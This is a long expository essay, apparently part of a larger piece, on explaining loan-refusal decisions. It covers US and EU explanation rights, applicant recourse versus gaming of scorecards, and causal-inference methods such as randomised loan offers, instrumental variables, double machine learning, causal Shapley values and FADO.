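The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives US lenders 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision. A lender that refuses a consumer loan must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. The reasons must be the principal ones for the refusal, and it is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

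The notice explains the lender's decision, not what causes default, so a lender can write a good one without knowing why people default. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if she can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The same applies to her own age when the system lawfully scores it.

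The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 50:

| | This applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
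| Length of credit history | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Income | 14 | 20 | 22 |
| Payment record | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 51 |

Compared with all applicants, her largest shortfall is 12 points for credit history, followed by 6 for income. Compared with those who just passed, her largest shortfall is 8 points for income, followed by 4 for credit history. The main reason for refusing her therefore depends on which comparison the lender uses, and both are acceptable.

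For a scorecard that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP's marginal method: −12, −6 and −2. So SHAP suits this job, at least for simple scorecards. When features interact, no feature has separate points, and it is less clear how to apply the commentary's two methods.

Other attributions could produce a misleading notice. SHAP's conditional method attributed part of a low score from Lender A to age, so a notice based on that attribution could list age as a reason even though the lender's model does not use age. The model's attributions can also be irrelevant. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the officer's assessment.

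On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on lenders' use of complex models (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The first confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The second said that a lender could not rely on the checklist in the regulator's sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately describe its decision (CFPB, 2023).

The duty to give reasons remains after the withdrawal because it comes from the regulation itself. The 2026 amendments apparently did not remove it either. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists changes to the effects test, the rules on discouraging applicants, special lending programmes and small-business data, but none to refusal notices. A lender with a complicated model still has to give specific reasons, with less official help in deciding how specific they should be.

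### Explanations under EU law

In the European Union, the main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor risk.

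The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used the personal data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

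The Court's suggestion closely resembles the clerk's experiment of changing one entry and comparing the scores. It answers the model question, so "With an income of 50,000 you would have passed" can be true even if income has no effect on whether anyone repays.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a second right. It applies when someone makes a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* notes. Like the first right, this one concerns the decision, not the causes of default.

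The start date of this right is less clear. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. The amended list of exceptions, in the EU AI Act's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not mention Article 86, so that article appears to apply already. But the 2026 amendments also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. The applicant's reading seems closer to the text, but the question looks unsettled.

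Article 13 of the Act deals with what the makers of a system must tell the organisations that use it, such as banks. Responsible AI in Finance's *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?* reads it as effectively giving customers a right to know what they could change to be approved, which seems too generous. But the paper raises the right practical question: if a bank tells an entrepreneur that 30% of her rejection was due to her debts, will paying off a loan get her approved?

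### Three ways to act on an explanation

When a refused applicant acts on an explanation, her action may or may not change her score, and it may or may not change her chance of repaying. Suppose a lender's model contains these rules:

- It subtracts 0.03 for each credit card, and 0.002 for each percentage point of her total card limit that she is using.
- It adds 0.10 for a premium bank account.
- It adds 0.01 for each extra 1,000 of income.

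The applicant has three cards, each with a limit of 2,000, and owes 1,800 in total, which is 30% of her combined limit. Her explanation gives the number of cards a negative weight, so she closes one that she never uses. Having fewer cards raises her score by 0.03. But she now owes 45% of her new limit of 4,000, and that rise of 15 percentage points lowers her score by 15 × 0.002 = 0.03, so her score stays the same. Her debts and income are also the same, so her chance of repaying probably hasn't changed either.

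Opening a premium account raises her score by 0.10. *Responsible AI in Finance* uses the same example and points out that such an account is probably a proxy for wealth and doesn't prevent default. Opening one doesn't make her wealthier or change whether she repays, and a monthly fee would make her slightly poorer.

**Raising her income.** She finds a job that pays 5,000 more, and her score rises by 0.05. If the job lasts, she will also find the instalments easier to pay, so both the score and her chance of repaying go up. (Typing a higher income into the form would raise only the score, and would be fraud.)

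She could not tell from LIME's weights for these features which result to expect. For the card, she needs to know what else in her file will change, and for the other two, what makes people repay. She can also improve her chance of repaying without changing her score, for example by signing a permanent employment contract when the lender doesn't ask about contracts.

### Recourse as an intervention

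*Recourse* is an action that a rejected applicant could take to get a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that advice about recourse should treat the action as an intervention in the world that affects her other features. A counterfactual explanation describes an application that would have passed, but not what would happen if she tried to make the changes it describes.

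In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

Her total is 200,000. If only the salary entry changes, she needs a salary of $100,000. But suppose people's savings equal 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Work out her personal amount from her present situation: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
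2. Set her salary to the new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate her savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Her new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The raise in the counterfactual explanation was two and a half times as large. In the card example, by contrast, ignoring what else changes makes the action look better than it is. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera propose searching for the easiest action that leads to approval after recalculating everything the action affects.

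This only works if the causal equations are right for the person receiving the advice. If she saves just 10% of her raise, her savings reach $26,000 and her total is 215,000, so the lender refuses her again. The position paper *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) classifies "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a counterfactual question about one individual. Answering one exactly requires the true causal model, which no lender has. A lender could still give cautious advice, such as a range of salaries instead of a single figure.

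### Gaming and improvement

The premium account would count as successful recourse under this definition, because opening it is a real action that leads to approval. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup object to this in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023). They distinguish *acceptance*, a change in the model's decision, from *improvement*, a change in the actual outcome the model is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a model uses vaccination and symptoms to predict whether someone has Covid. A person who takes medicine for the symptoms may get a more favorable prediction but is still infected.

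They propose recommending only actions that are likely to improve the outcome, then using a decision model that remains accurate after people have acted, so that an applicant who improves should also be accepted. This again depends on knowing correctly how the features affect each other, and now also what causes repayment.

Miller, Milli and Hardt make a similar distinction from the lender's side in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). They call a change in someone's features *gaming* if the outcome stays the same, and *improvement* if the outcome changes too. They prove that designing a scoring rule that encourages improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. Roughly, anyone with a reliable way to design such rules could use it to find out which features cause the outcome. An attribution can't identify those causes, because it describes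 a model that may use causes and proxies alike.

Gaming the model also destroys the pattern that made gaming worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 borrowers with premium accounts repay 90% of the time and 1,000 without them repay 80% of the time. If the second group learns about the bonus and opens accounts too, the model will give it to all 2,000, but still only 85% of them will repay. The lender will eventually retrain the model, the bonus will disappear, and the applicants will have paid their account fees for nothing.

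Gaming can sometimes benefit the lender. An applicant with a secure job that the form doesn't ask about may be a better risk than her score suggests, and the premium account might get her a loan that she will repay. But a loan obtained this way could harm an applicant who can't afford the instalments. A lender that gives advice should at least say whether it expects an action to improve an applicant's finances or only her score.

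### What to tell an applicant about her age

Age is the extreme case, because a 26-year-old can only wait to get older. She can still use the explanation to check that the lender has her correct date of birth, or to ask whether the law allows the lender to use her age in scoring. To be helpful, a lender might prefer to list only things she can change, but in the US it must include age in the notice if age was a principal reason.

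Suppose she scored 0.62, the pass mark is 0.70, and LIME's line reads "age 30 or under: -0.20". The lender has also rescored her application with an age of 31 and every other entry unchanged, and the result was 0.82. A statement that overclaims might be:

> We declined your application because your age makes you 20% less likely to repay. Borrowers become more reliable after 30, so you should qualify then.

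The first sentence turns a change in the score into an effect of youth on repayment. The second is a forecast about her future, based on a model that has only compared different people. An accurate statement can use the same attribution, supported by the rescoring. It should also reject the causal reading explicitly, since the warning that did so in Tešić and Hahn's experiment reduced the effect of the explanations:

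> We declined your application because its score was 0.62 and our minimum is 0.70. Your age was the main factor that lowered the score. With an age of 31 and everything else on the form unchanged, the score would have been 0.82. This describes how our scoring system treats age, but it does not show that being young makes you or anyone else less likely to repay. If your date of birth or any other detail we hold is wrong, please tell us and we will reconsider your application.

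## Methods that estimate causal effects

A lender that wants to know what makes people repay needs more than its scoring model. It can run an experiment, study a case where borrowers were treated differently almost by chance, or compare borrowers in its existing records and adjust for other differences between them.

### A randomised loan offer

In ordinary loan records, borrowers who pay more interest probably default more often, so a model would predict more defaults at higher rates. This association could have several sources. Lenders charge risky people more, and people who accept an expensive loan may be desperate. A high rate may also cause defaults itself, by making the loan harder or less worthwhile to repay.

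In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated these explanations with an experiment at a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. The lender mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment histories. It normally charged 7.75% to 11.75% a month on a four-month loan, depending on the client's risk category. For the experiment, the researchers picked rates at random within each category, from 3.25% up to the client's normal rate, which removed the lender's own pricing as an explanation.

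A single random rate would still have mixed up who accepts an expensive loan with what the expense does to them. Karlan and Zinman therefore varied three things:

- The *offer rate* appeared in the letter, so it influenced who applied.
- The *contract rate* was what the borrower actually paid. For 41% of clients it was lower than the offer rate, and they found out only after the lender had approved them.
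- A promise, made to 47% of clients after they had settled the loan's other terms, kept their low rate for any new loans over the next year if they stayed in good standing.

Suppose two people accept a loan offer at 11%, and one of them then gets a surprise rate of 7%. Both responded to the same offer, so on average a difference in repayment between such people is due to the rate they pay. Now suppose two people both pay 7%, but one accepted an offer at 11% and the other accepted an offer at 7%. A difference in repayment between such people is due to differences in who accepts each offer.

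In all, 4,348 people took a loan. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points:

| | Share of debt past due | Share of months in arrears | Loans in collection |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Average | 9 | 22 | 12 |
| Promise of cheap future loans | −1.9 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Contract rate, per extra point a month | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Offer rate, per extra point a month | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |

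The promise, which rewarded repayment, reduced default by 13% to 21% of its average level, depending on the measure. The evidence for the other two effects was weak. None of the offer-rate estimates was statistically significant, and only one of the contract-rate estimates was, marginally. The researchers introduced the promise for the experiment, so a model trained on the lender's earlier records could not have given it a weight.

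The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points on the 2.8-point estimate. The clients also had good repayment records, and first-time borrowers, who defaulted twice as often at this lender, might respond differently.

### How much mortgage default does negative equity cause?

Researchers cannot randomly cut the value of people's homes, so *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) uses a natural experiment. It studies American borrowers with *negative equity*, or "underwater" borrowers, who owe more than their home is worth. In the bank data, 8.7% of underwater borrowers defaulted in 2011, compared with 1.2% of those who owed at most 80% of their home's value. A predictive model would give negative equity a large weight. A plausible explanation is that people stop paying for a house that is worth less than the loan.

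Ganong and Noel asked what share of underwater defaults would not have happened without the negative equity. If being underwater multiplies the risk of default by r, the share is 1 − 1/r. Their answer depended heavily on the method:

| Comparison | Risk multiplied by | Share of underwater defaults caused by negative equity |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Allowing only for city and regional trends | 4.5 | 78% |
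| Also adjusting for recorded features of the loan, borrower and city | 3.8 | 73% |
| Using a natural experiment in house prices | 1.4 | 30% |

Mortgage records do not include recent job losses or illnesses, which can be more common where house prices are falling. Because adjusting for the recorded features barely changed the answer, an analyst who stopped at the second row might have wrongly thought confounding was a minor problem.

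The third row uses an *instrumental variable*, which changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. When regional house prices move, prices in some cities always swing more than in others, probably because it is harder to build there. When regional prices fall, more borrowers in those cities end up owing more than their homes are worth, for reasons that have little to do with their own finances.

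This only works if falling prices affect default solely by putting borrowers underwater. The assumption would fail if residents responded to falling prices by spending less, and local firms then cut jobs. Ganong and Noel argue that such a failure would make the 30% estimate too high. They also repeated the analysis for retirees on fixed incomes, who are less exposed to local job losses, and got 12% to 14%. Gupta and Hansman used another natural experiment, in which adjustable-rate mortgages were tied to different interest-rate indexes that unexpectedly diverged, leaving similar borrowers with different debts. Their study implies a share of about 50% for those borrowers. The estimates vary a lot, but all are well below 73%.

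To measure the role of events such as job loss, Ganong and Noel looked at income paid into borrowers' bank accounts. People who owe less than their home is worth can't be defaulting because of negative equity, so the researchers assumed that some other event must be responsible. Around the time these people defaulted, their monthly income had fallen by an average of 0.928 mortgage payments. For underwater defaulters the fall was 0.871, and for underwater borrowers in general it was 0.009. If underwater defaulters were simply walking away from a bad investment, their incomes should have looked like those of other underwater borrowers. Instead, they had suffered almost the whole drop:

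(0.871 − 0.009) / (0.928 − 0.009) = 0.94

Of the underwater defaults, 94% required a bad event and 30% required negative equity. These add up to 124% because 24% required both. SHAP values can't represent this overlap because they have to add up to the difference between a score and the average score.

Earlier studies estimated that negative equity alone caused 30% to 70% of defaults in the Great Recession. Ganong and Noel, who estimate 6%, attribute the difference to measurement error. Many researchers had used the regional unemployment rate to approximate a borrower's own troubles, and when a cause is measured noisily, its effect is underestimated. They cite a 2010 study titled "Negative Equity Trumps Unemployment in Predicting Mortgage Defaults". That title can be right about prediction even if job losses and similar events cause nearly all the defaults.

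### Double machine learning

Without an experiment of either kind, a lender has to adjust its records for confounders. *Double machine learning* does this with ordinary predictive models. Let X be the suspected cause, such as the interest rate, Y repayment, and Z the recorded confounders. The simplest version assumes that

Y = θX + g(Z) + e
X = m(Z) + v

where θ is the effect of interest, g and m can be complicated functions, and e and v are what remains. Dillon and colleagues describe three steps:

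1. Train a model to predict X from Z, and subtract its prediction from the actual X. Call the remainder X̃.
2. Train a model to predict Y from Z, and subtract its prediction from the actual Y. Call the remainder Ỹ.
3. Fit a line that predicts Ỹ from X̃. Its slope is the estimate of θ, which is Σ X̃Ỹ / Σ X̃².

The predictions for each borrower come from models trained on other borrowers. Otherwise a flexible model could memorise each borrower's interest rate and leave no unexplained variation for the third step.

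Imagine a lender whose borrowers have either a short or a long credit history, in equal numbers:

| Credit history | Interest rate | Repay | X̃ | Ỹ |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Short | 15% | 79% | +1 | −0.01 |
| Short | 13% | 81% | −1 | +0.01 |
| Long | 11% | 89% | +1 | −0.01 |
| Long | 9% | 91% | −1 | +0.01 |

In a line fitted to the raw figures, each extra point of interest appears to lower repayment by 2.2 percentage points. Most of that drop is due to credit history, because people with short histories pay more interest and repay less often. The first two steps subtract the average for each type of borrower, and the slope of what remains is −0.01, a drop in repayment of one percentage point for each extra point of interest.

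This is the causal effect only if Z meets the back-door condition, meaning it includes the confounders and excludes anything the interest rate affects. The rate must also vary among people with the same Z. If the lender charged everyone with a short history 14%, X̃ would be zero for all of them and they would provide no information about the effect.

In the simulated subscription business, ad spending met both requirements because the data included its confounders and some of its variation was random. Double machine learning gave no evidence that ad spending affected renewal (p = 0.85). The true effect in the simulation is zero, although a high p-value alone doesn't prove that.

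The method's estimate for discounts was badly wrong because the data did not record how much customers needed the product. The first two steps removed only the parts of discounts and renewal that the recorded features could predict. What remained of both still depended on need, so the third step counted the effect of need as an effect of discounts. More accurate models in the first two steps would not have fixed this.

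Adjusting for a feature can hide part of another feature's effect. It can also reverse the sign of the estimate, as adding credit history did for age when the lender had no record of parents' help. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge the first risk but say that adjusting is generally safer when analysts are unsure whether to do it, which seems too reassuring.

Age is an especially poor fit for this method because there is very little to adjust for. Income, savings and credit history are mediators, so Z can't include them if the lender wants the total effect of age. Z also can't include year of birth if the records come from a single date.

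### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* shows how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, although it can't find one. In the interest-rate example, borrowers with the same history repay 2 percentage points less often when they pay the higher rate. Suppose loan officers set the higher rate partly because they saw signs of gambling at the interview. By the omitted-variable formula, gambling accounts for the whole gap if the drop it causes in the probability of repayment, times the extra share of gamblers among borrowers charged the higher rate, equals 0.02.

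Many pairs of numbers meet this condition, so it helps to compare them with a confounder the lender has measured. At the same interest rate, borrowers with a short credit history repay 6 percentage points less often than those with a long one. If gambling lowered repayment by the same amount, it would have to be 33 points more common among borrowers charged the higher rate, since 0.06 × 0.33 is about 0.02. So large a difference is hard to believe if a computer set the rates using only the recorded features, but easier to believe if officers read applicants' bank statements and used their own judgement.

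Ganong and Noel make a similar check by considering the extreme case in which the whole association between negative equity and default is causal. Even then, about a quarter of underwater defaults would be due entirely to other events. Their claim that such defaults are common therefore doesn't depend on the instrument, though their estimate of 70% does.

### Shapley values with a causal graph

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the attributions. Frye and colleagues proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, a method that reveals features only in orders that put causes before their effects. If income affects savings, the method always reveals income before savings. It fills in missing features the same way the conditional version of SHAP does.

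Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead change how the method fills in missing features. For a set of known features S, they calculate

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

v(S) is the average score if someone set the known features, S, to the applicant's values and the other features responded according to the causal graph. Each feature's attribution is the change in v when that feature is added to S, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

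Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for each 1,000 of savings and ignores income. On average, people with 20,000 less income have 6,000 less in savings. An applicant's income is 20,000 below average and her savings are 8,000 below average, so her score is 0.08 below average. The methods divide that shortfall as follows:

| | Income raises savings | Family wealth raises both |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
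| Marginal SHAP | income 0, savings −0.08 | income 0, savings −0.08 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | income −0.06, savings −0.02 | income −0.03, savings −0.05 |
| Causal Shapley | income −0.03, savings −0.05 | income 0, savings −0.08 |

If family wealth drives both income and savings, giving the applicant a raise won't change her savings or her score, so income's attribution should be zero. Causal Shapley values give that result, but asymmetric Shapley values don't, because neither feature causes the other and there is no causal order for the method to use.

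The lender can't use its data to choose between the columns, since income and savings have the same correlation in both. If it wrongly assumes that income raises savings, causal Shapley values will attribute 0.03 of the shortfall to income, and the applicant may expect a raise to help her score when it won't.

The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues can be computed without a complete causal graph. A user can instead group the features, order the groups, and specify whether the features within each group share a hidden cause or affect each other. The researchers illustrated the method with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, comparing a day in October 2012 with one in December. Both days were about 13 degrees and had similar predictions. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both, based on temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season,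 since 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. This explanation is more natural, but the example did not test its accuracy because nobody knew the right attributions for those days.

They also found a weakness in the asymmetric version. In one example, two features had equal attributions of 1/4. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength between them, which does not affect the data, changed the attributions to 0 and 1/2.

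Unlike cc-Shapley, both methods explain the score f(X), not repayment. Even with a perfect graph, they would describe how a change in income would affect the model's prediction, and the model could be wrong about who repays.

### Dividing up the effect of several actions

Georgiades and Varnava's Causal Attribution Score (CAS) estimates how much each of several actions affects an outcome. The user names the actions, estimates the outcome for people with a given profile under each combination of them, and divides the total effect among the actions using Shapley values.

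For instance, suppose 80% of a certain type of borrower would repay with no help, 86% with automatic payments, 84% with text reminders, and 86% with both. Together, the two actions raise repayment by 6 points. Automatic payments add 6 points if they come first and 2 if they come second, an average of 4. Reminders add 4 or 0, an average of 2. CAS then turns these into shares of the total, which are 67% and 33%. (When some effects are negative, it uses their sizes without the signs.)

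The shares would be the same if the effects were 0.04 and 0.02 points. Georgiades and Varnava therefore say that anyone choosing an action should look at the effects as well as the shares.

CAS needs the usual assumptions for estimating effects from records: no confounders are missing, the actions are clearly defined, people with similar profiles received different combinations of actions, and any effect of one person's treatment on others is modeled. Georgiades and Varnava tested CAS on simulated data with three actions whose effects they knew. Its average error in the shares was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a method that considered each action separately. CAS picked the most important action for 80% of people, and the simpler method for 78%. When the actions did not interact, CAS had no advantage.

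The simulation had no hidden confounder, because recorded features and chance determined who received each action. It therefore shows that CAS divides effects well when it can estimate them. If organised people were more likely to choose automatic payments and the lender hadn't recorded who was organised, CAS would attribute some of the benefit of being organised to the payments.

A related score, Feature-CAS, measures how much each feature accounts for differences between people in an estimated effect. Georgiades and Varnava applied it to a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th among the features that predicted how long people stayed unemployed, but 2nd among those that accounted for differences in the bonus's estimated effect. Similarly, a feature that does little to predict who will repay could help a lender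 decide whom to enrol in automatic payments.

In their other dataset, on retirement savings plans, age ranked second, meaning that the estimated effect of plan eligibility varied with age. The researchers warn against reading this as the effect of age itself. Estimates for individuals were also unstable. Across five different splits of the data, the estimated effect of eligibility on one typical person's assets averaged about $7,200, with a standard deviation of about $1,800.

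### A network trained on simulated causes

FADO (Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators) does not ask the user for a graph or a list of actions. Flaxman and colleagues generated a huge number of artificial tables from causal systems they had written, so they could calculate the true effect of every feature. They then trained a neural network to predict those effects from the tables alone. For each feature, the target is

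E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]

divided by the standard deviation of Y. Since FADO standardises the features, this compares setting a feature one standard deviation above its average with setting it one below.

The causal assumptions are made in choosing which systems to simulate. Flaxman and colleagues prove that when several systems could have produced the same table, the best possible network of this kind outputs the average of their effects, weighted by how common each system was in training. In the three worlds with identical records, automatic payment had effects of +0.20, 0 and −0.05. If those worlds were equally common in the training data, that network would output +0.05 before rescaling, which is wrong in all three.

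Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on new simulated systems from the same families it had trained on. The table shows the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects, for systems with five features:

| Simulated system | FADO | SHAP | Double machine learning |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Linear, noise not normally distributed | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Linear, normally distributed noise | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
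| With a hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

FADO did much better than the other two methods, and best where the shape of the noise helps identify which variable causes which. The comparison puts double machine learning at a disadvantage because that method needs an analyst to choose a cause and suitable confounders, but here the researchers applied it to each feature in turn.

FADO's results on other data were mixed. One test combined real features with simulated outcomes and added decoy features that had no effect. In the simplest setting, FADO estimated an average effect of 0.53 for a decoy that was a proxy for a real cause, while ordinary regression estimated 0.01. FADO did better on a decoy that leaked the outcome, with an error of 0.52 compared with 1.04 for regression. In a real marketing experiment, FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for a leak that the researchers had inserted,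 and it missed the effect of the e-mail, estimating it at −0.01.

FADO's estimates also had a correlation of 0.85 with the results of 124 real randomised trials. But in a randomised trial, the difference between the two groups already gives the effect, so this comparison doesn't test whether FADO can deal with confounding. Flaxman and colleagues say FADO is useful for ranking features and finding causes, but doesn't accurately estimate the size of effects. A bigger worry for a lender is that nobody knows whether real loan records resemble the simulated systems.

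### Is every explanation a causal problem?

Karimi argues in *Position* that researchers disagree about explanations because they have ignored the causal model behind the data. The paper lists six questions that explanations try to answer, from what generates the data to why a decision would have been different. It proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six, and that any other model gives a wrong answer to at least one.

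The second proof is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. It also doesn't show that a wrong model gives a wrong answer to the question someone asked. A lender could be wrong about how age affects savings and still be right about the effect of automatic payments, especially if it had randomised them.

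Karimi's argument also covers two systems, a lender's model and the borrowers themselves. LIME can help with questions about how the lender's model works, since the model itself is then the relevant causal system. The true causal model of borrowers matters when someone asks what would make them repay, or what a refused applicant should do.

One objection to causal methods is that they only move the difficulty into assumptions that people can rarely check. Karimi anticipates this objection and accepts much of it. Learning a causal graph from data can require an enormous sample, and even unlimited data may leave several graphs possible. Karimi still argues that working openly on this hard problem is better than continuing to invent explanation methods with no standard for judging them, but accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies.

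Afroogh and colleagues propose shifting effort from explaining opaque models to having experts verify their predictions. This is sensible for a lender that only needs accurate scores, but it would not answer the causal question, because checking predictions against repayment would give the same results in all three worlds.

Every method relies on assumptions, but some assumptions are much easier to check than others. Karlan and Zinman could confirm that clients' decisions to apply were unrelated to the contract rates, which the clients had not yet seen. Ganong and Noel could test their instrument on retirees. A loan officer can read the list of confounders used in double machine learning and point out what is missing. FADO's assumptions are harder to challenge because they are spread over a large collection of simulated systems that have no particular connection to lending.

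When nobody can defend the assumptions, the lender should report a range of possible effects, even if it is as wide as the one for automatic payment, where the records were consistent with any effect from −0.40 to +0.60. The lender will usually have to report a range for the effect of age too.

The lender can learn more by experimenting with things it controls. Suppose it randomly selects half of its new borrowers under 30 and gives them smaller instalments over a longer term. If 86% of them repay, compared with 80% of the others, then the original instalments were causing some of the defaults among young borrowers. The lender can act on that without knowing how age itself affects repayment.
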